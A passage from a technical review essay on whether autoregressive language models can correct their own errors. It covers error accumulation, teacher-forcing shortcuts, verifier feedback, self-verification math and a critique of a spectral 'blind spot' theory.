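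If key tokens remain 9% of the text, reliability still decays exponentially. At 10,000 tokens there would be 900 key tokens and a success rate of about 0.01%. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing once the text has established the main facts. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, reliability levels off. Both results also require the error rate on the other tokens to approach zero quickly enough. These assumptions are plausible for a long essay about one decision, but less so for a long calculation, where each step can be decisive. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis and have not fitted the formula to data.

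They also cite the success of majority voting as evidence that errors aren't uniform and independent. But voting can work under LeCun's formula too. If 37% of responses are right and the wrong ones are spread across many different answers, the right answer is the most common.

In Majumdar (2026), *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, the loss of reliability likewise depends on the task, through the correlations between output tokens. Majumdar also argues that each task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much uncertainty the available context can resolve. Intrinsic self-correction cannot raise that ceiling because it adds no outside information.

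### Failing to carry out a plan and failing to learn one

LeCun's argument concerns errors a model makes while generating text, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish from failures in training in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They derive the exponential formula for a task with only one correct response, assuming that the model has the same small error rate at each step whenever the text so far is correct. They point out that such a model has learned the task almost perfectly. A program that checked the model's output and backtracked after errors might therefore get the right answer.

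During training, by contrast, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple path-finding task to show how this can go wrong. Several paths lead outward from a central starting point, and only one ends at the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. An easy solution is to trace the path backward from the goal and then reverse it.

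With teacher forcing, the model can predict almost every point on the path without knowing where the goal is, because it sees the previous correct point and only has to look up the one connection that leads outward from there. The exception is the first point after the start, where it must choose between the paths. Because the shortcut works everywhere else, training does little to teach the model how to choose. When it later writes a path by itself, it can pick the wrong one and then follow it to the end without error.

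Transformers and Mamba models both failed at this task, even on new examples of the kind they had trained on, so the failure isn't specific to the Transformer. Training models to predict several future tokens at once solved the problem in some settings. Nearly all of the risk in this task lies in a single choice, which makes that choice an extreme case of a key token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program added afterwards could recover a plan the model never learned. They are right about the plan, but a program could still find the answer by checking whether the model's path ends at the goal and making the model try again if it doesn't. With five paths, a random guess is right one time in five. A model can therefore correct an error through trial and checking even if it can't identify why its first choice was wrong.

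### When errors grow with length

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies when small errors in a trained model add up over a sequence. It uses squared Hellinger distance to compare the distribution of whole sequences that the model generates with the distribution it was meant to learn. This distance is zero when the two are identical.

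The answer depends on whether the network can represent the target distribution with some setting of its weights. If it can, a result by Foster and colleagues bounds the distance after training on m sequences by

2 log(|Π|/δ) / m,

where |Π| is the number of distributions the network can represent and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The length of the sequences does not appear. For a given network class and number of training sequences, longer outputs therefore need not be further from the target. This contradicts the assumption of a fixed error rate per token, under which the distance would grow with length.

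If the network cannot represent the target, errors can grow with sequence length. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some setting of the weights has a distance of at most ε² from the target, but next-token training selects one whose distance is on the order of ε²H, where H is the number of tokens. If ε² is 0.001, the distance could become large within about a thousand tokens. They prove that any training objective that adds up separate losses for each token can have this problem. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the one they analyze is impractical to compute.

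Writing one token at a time does not inevitably make errors accumulate. Errors can also accumulate because the network is too limited for its data, combined with the way it was trained. But a model that matches its data perfectly will also reproduce the errors in that data, as Allen-Zhu and Li's grammar models did.

### Refining an answer from accurate critiques

Some theorists have proved that Transformers can correct errors under certain conditions. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction Through In-Context Alignment*, Yifei Wang and colleagues study a model that sees several attempted answers, each with a score, and must produce a better one. To make the mathematics manageable, they replace language with linear regression, so answers are vectors, and better answers are closer to the true one.

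For two attempts, they prove that one attention layer with two heads can carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard method for improving a prediction in small steps. If y₁ is the attempt with the higher score and y₂ the other, the step changes the current prediction by

2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂),

where η sets the step size and β₂, between 0 and 1, is larger when the prediction is closer to y₂. The prediction therefore moves in the direction that leads from the worse attempt to the better one. Suppose that the attempts are 10 and 14, the prediction is 12, and η is 0.25. Both attempts are equally far away, so β₂ is 0.5. If the score favors 10, the prediction moves to 11. If a faulty critique favors 14, it moves to 13.

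For N attempts, the construction uses N − 1 Transformer blocks with three attention heads each, and each block handles the best remaining attempt. The proof takes the scores as input, so it doesn't cover how a model would score its own answers. It also omits normalization layers and combines each question, answer and score into a single token.

Wang and colleagues also trained small Transformers on artificial problems of this kind. The models learned to use the scores, and their errors grew as random scores replaced more of the real ones. Models with only five layers or a single attention head did much worse. Training can therefore find suitable weights, at least when the training data consist of scored attempts.

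The accuracy of the critique also mattered in tests on language models. On BBQ, Vicuna 7B benefited from up to three rounds of revision when given correct critiques, but began to get worse after about one round when it used its own. Very small models failed to improve even with accurate critiques. Self-correction worked best against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. The models could recognize harmful responses almost perfectly, and a self-check cut the success rate of one attack on Vicuna from 95% to 1%.

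### Learning from a verifier's feedback

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, by Baihe Huang, Shanda Li and colleagues, considers a model that tries different methods and receives a score after each attempt. The paper shows how to build one larger Transformer that contains K specialist Transformers and a component that learns from the scores which specialist to use, a problem known as online learning.

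The construction places the specialists' attention heads side by side. A token written before each attempt names the chosen specialist, and the attention of all the others then goes to a position where it has no effect. If the best specialist falls short of the highest possible score by λ on average, the expected score of attempt T falls short by at most

λ + reg(T),

where reg(T) is the remaining cost of not yet knowing which specialist is best. With a suitable learning component, this cost shrinks toward zero as the number of attempts grows.

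The theorem assumes a verifier outside the model, so it does not concern intrinsic self-correction. One of the specialists must also already be able to solve the problem. The combined model "corrects" a bad answer by switching to another method, which doesn't require identifying what was wrong with the first. The construction covers only Transformers without the usual MLP layers and relies on a special positional encoding.

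In the accompanying experiment, the model had to copy a short string if a logical formula was satisfiable and reverse it if not. Without feedback, accuracy stayed at about 63% regardless of model size, but larger models became nearly perfect with it. Because there were only two possible answers, telling the model that one was wrong essentially revealed the other. The experiment therefore shows that trained Transformers can use feedback on their answers, but not that they can judge those answers themselves.

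The paper also calculates how many samples a reliable verifier saves. If the right answer is more probable than the next most probable answer by Δ, majority voting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while picking the answer that a perfect verifier scores highest needs only about 1/Δ. For a gap of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 samples compared with 10.

### A proof that imperfect checking can help

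In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analyze a model that checks its own steps. A problem takes n steps, and each step the model proposes is correct with probability μ. The model then either accepts the step or rejects it and tries again. Let e₋ be the probability that it rejects a correct step, and e₊ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Once the model accepts a wrong step, it can no longer reach the right answer.

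The proof is short. On any attempt, the model accepts a correct step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. Otherwise it tries again under the same conditions. With unlimited attempts, the probability that the step it finally accepts is correct is therefore

q = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

Without checking, the model solves the whole problem with probability μⁿ, and with checking it does so with probability qⁿ. Checking helps if q is greater than μ. Dividing both sides by μ and multiplying by the denominator of q turns this condition into

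1 − e₋ > μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊.

Subtracting μ(1 − e₋) from both sides leaves (1 − μ)(1 − e₋) > (1 − μ)e₊, which simplifies to

e₋ + e₊ < 1.

To gain from checking, the model must reject wrong steps more often than correct ones, which means having a positive d′, the sensitivity score that Kou and colleagues measured. A checker that rejects steps at random gives e₋ + e₊ = 1 and no gain. A weak checker may improve accuracy only slightly. If 80% of proposed steps are correct (μ), and the checker rejects 45% of correct steps (e₋) and accepts 50% of wrong ones (e₊), then 81.5% of accepted steps are correct.

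The proof applies to any process that proposes and checks steps, and it uses no special property of Transformers. It also doesn't explain why a model's checks would be better than random. In arguing for a temperature of zero, Dancheng Liu and colleagues also assume, without explaining why, that the model's most likely verdict is usually right.

The condition also assumes that repeated attempts are equally likely to succeed. In practice, a rejected attempt may mean that the step is hard for this model, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too. Yu and colleagues show that checking then helps only if the model rejects correct steps less often. A limit on attempts also makes false rejections more harmful, because each one uses up an attempt.

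Checking alone doesn't prevent exponential decay, because the model may accept a permanent error at any step. Yu and colleagues therefore analyze a model that can go back to earlier steps after several rejected attempts. The table applies their formulas to an example from the paper, in which μ = 80%, e₋ = 30% and e₊ = 20%. After a wrong step, the model rejects any further step with probability 80%. In the last column, it goes back after three rejections.

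| Steps in the problem | No checking | Check and retry | Check, retry and go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% | 74% |
| 100 | below 0.0001% | 0.1% | 74% |

Accuracy levels off in the last column because the model checks for errors at every later step, so longer problems give it more chances to detect a wrong path. This works only if wrong states are recognizable. In Sudoku, a wrong digit often leads to a visible conflict, while a wrong intermediate result in multiplication looks like any other number. Consistent with this, backtracking helped Yu and colleagues' models in Sudoku but not in multiplication.

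Those models were Transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained on an expert verifier's labels to check steps. Checking and retrying improved accuracy for most of them. Reinforcement learning then made them reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, without making them better at telling the two apart.

### From "some weights" to "every trained Transformer"

Wang et al. and Baihe Huang et al. prove that there are weights that let a Transformer self-correct. Proving that self-correction is universal among Transformers would also require showing that training produces such weights.

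Training may not find a solution even when a Transformer can represent it. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, a Transformer could succeed by working backward from the goal, but ordinary next-token training led to a shortcut instead. Training could fail in a similar way to produce self-correction, even if some Transformer provably can compare and improve its drafts.

The next-token training objective alone also cannot guarantee that a model will correct mistakes, because it penalizes the model only for its predictions on text in the training data. If a certain kind of mistake never appears there, a model that corrects it and a model that builds on it can have the same training loss. If the mistake does appear, a model that fits the data perfectly will correct it as often as the people who wrote the text did.

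Undetermined behavior can still be good. In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant argues against expecting a model to give correct predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data. Another replies that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true. The grammar models trained only on valid strings partly support both views, because they recovered from some damaged strings but not from most.

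To support universal self-correction, a theorem would have to describe a broad class of training data, show that training on it reliably produces models that detect errors, and prove a minimum rate at which those models repair their own mistakes. None of the positive theorems above does this. The negative results have similar limits. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can grow with length for some combinations of network and data, but not that they do so in every language model.

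### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu propose a criterion that would apply to all Transformers that generate text from left to right. With their theory, published in July 2026, they aim to explain the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured and to predict when a word like "Wait" will remove it.

The theory follows a small disturbance in the model's hidden state. At each step t, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how a small change in the state hₜ₋₁ affects the next state, hₜ. Multiplying these matrices gives an operator F for the whole sequence. Its spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines whether a disturbance would eventually grow or shrink if F acted on it again and again. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a marker triggers correction exactly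 when its strength κ exceeds

κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

Here κ is the size of the change that the marker makes to the hidden state, divided by the sum of that size and the size of the state.

The operator does not describe how a Transformer generates text. Its update rule adds a change to the previous state to get the next one. In a Transformer, this happens from layer to layer at a single position, but Petrova and Vejsiu apply the rule from token to token. Their theory therefore leaves out attention to earlier tokens, which is the main way an early error or the original question influences later text.

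The proof of the blind-spot criterion also has gaps. According to the proof, an error whose effect does not fade makes the model confident in the wrong continuation, so the model cannot detect it. But an error that leaves a lasting trace might be easier to detect. A spectral radius below 1 also doesn't ensure that an error fades within one sequence. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 100) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (100, 0.5), which is about a hundred times as long.

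The derivation of the threshold contradicts the theorem. Petrova and Vejsiu calculate that, in the worst case, a marker raises the largest eigenvalue from ρ to ρ + κ(1 + ρ). By their own criterion, correction works only if this eigenvalue stays below 1, so κ must be smaller than κ*, whereas the theorem requires it to be larger. The paper reverses the inequality by remarking that the marker has to overcome the worst case, without deriving the reversed condition.

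Even as stated, the threshold κ* does not apply to models that have a blind spot. It is positive only when ρ is below 1, and under the theory such models have no blind spot. When ρ is 1 or more, κ* is zero or negative, so any marker exceeds it. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is "vacuous" there and that reinforcement learning must lower ρ first. But Tsui's models corrected many more errors after "Wait" without any further training, which is the effect the theory is supposed to explain.

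Petrova and Vejsiu test the threshold on "Wait" by comparing its strength (about 0.243) with κ* at ρ = 0.95 (about 0.026). None of the language models they report has a ρ of 0.95. The models with supervised fine-tuning had values between 1.08 and 1.42, and those trained with reinforcement learning had values between 0.74 and 0.91.

Petrova and Vejsiu describe the threshold as "recovering" the 89.3% reduction that Tsui found, but a threshold only separates markers that work from markers that don't, and no formula in the paper derives 89.3% from κ and ρ. They also write that the theory "retrodicts" the result, which is more accurate than "predicts" because Tsui had already published the figure. A real prediction would require measuring κ and ρ beforehand for several words and models, then using those values to forecast how often each word leads to a correction.

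The experimental results raise further doubts. The paper gives 64.5% as the average blind spot of its four text models without any correction method, but the rates it lists for those models average 35.7%. The 64.5% figure is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models. The paper also reports that predictions match measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2%. The theory predicts only whether a model has a blind spot, not its size, so it cannot have such an error. The analysis section attributes the 3.2% to a straight line fitted to the measurements.

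Tsui's own data are evidence against using κ to predict which markers work. κ measures only how far a marker moves the hidden state, not in which direction. If that were enough to predict which markers work, an irrelevant word that moved the state equally far should work equally well. But in Tsui's steering test on Llama 3.1 8B, a random shift of the same size as the effective one did nothing.

Petrova and Vejsiu also claim to prove that supervised fine-tuning on error-free examples cannot teach self-correction. Their criterion requires a certain matrix to have a norm (a measure of its size) below 1. They show that the matrix is zero under such fine-tuning but call its norm "undefined". A zero matrix has a norm of 0, which meets the criterion.

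Even if the theory were sound, the reported values of ρ would not support the claim that the blind spot is universal among Transformers. All the models were Transformers, but ρ was above 1 in the fine-tuned language models and below 1 in those trained with reinforcement learning.
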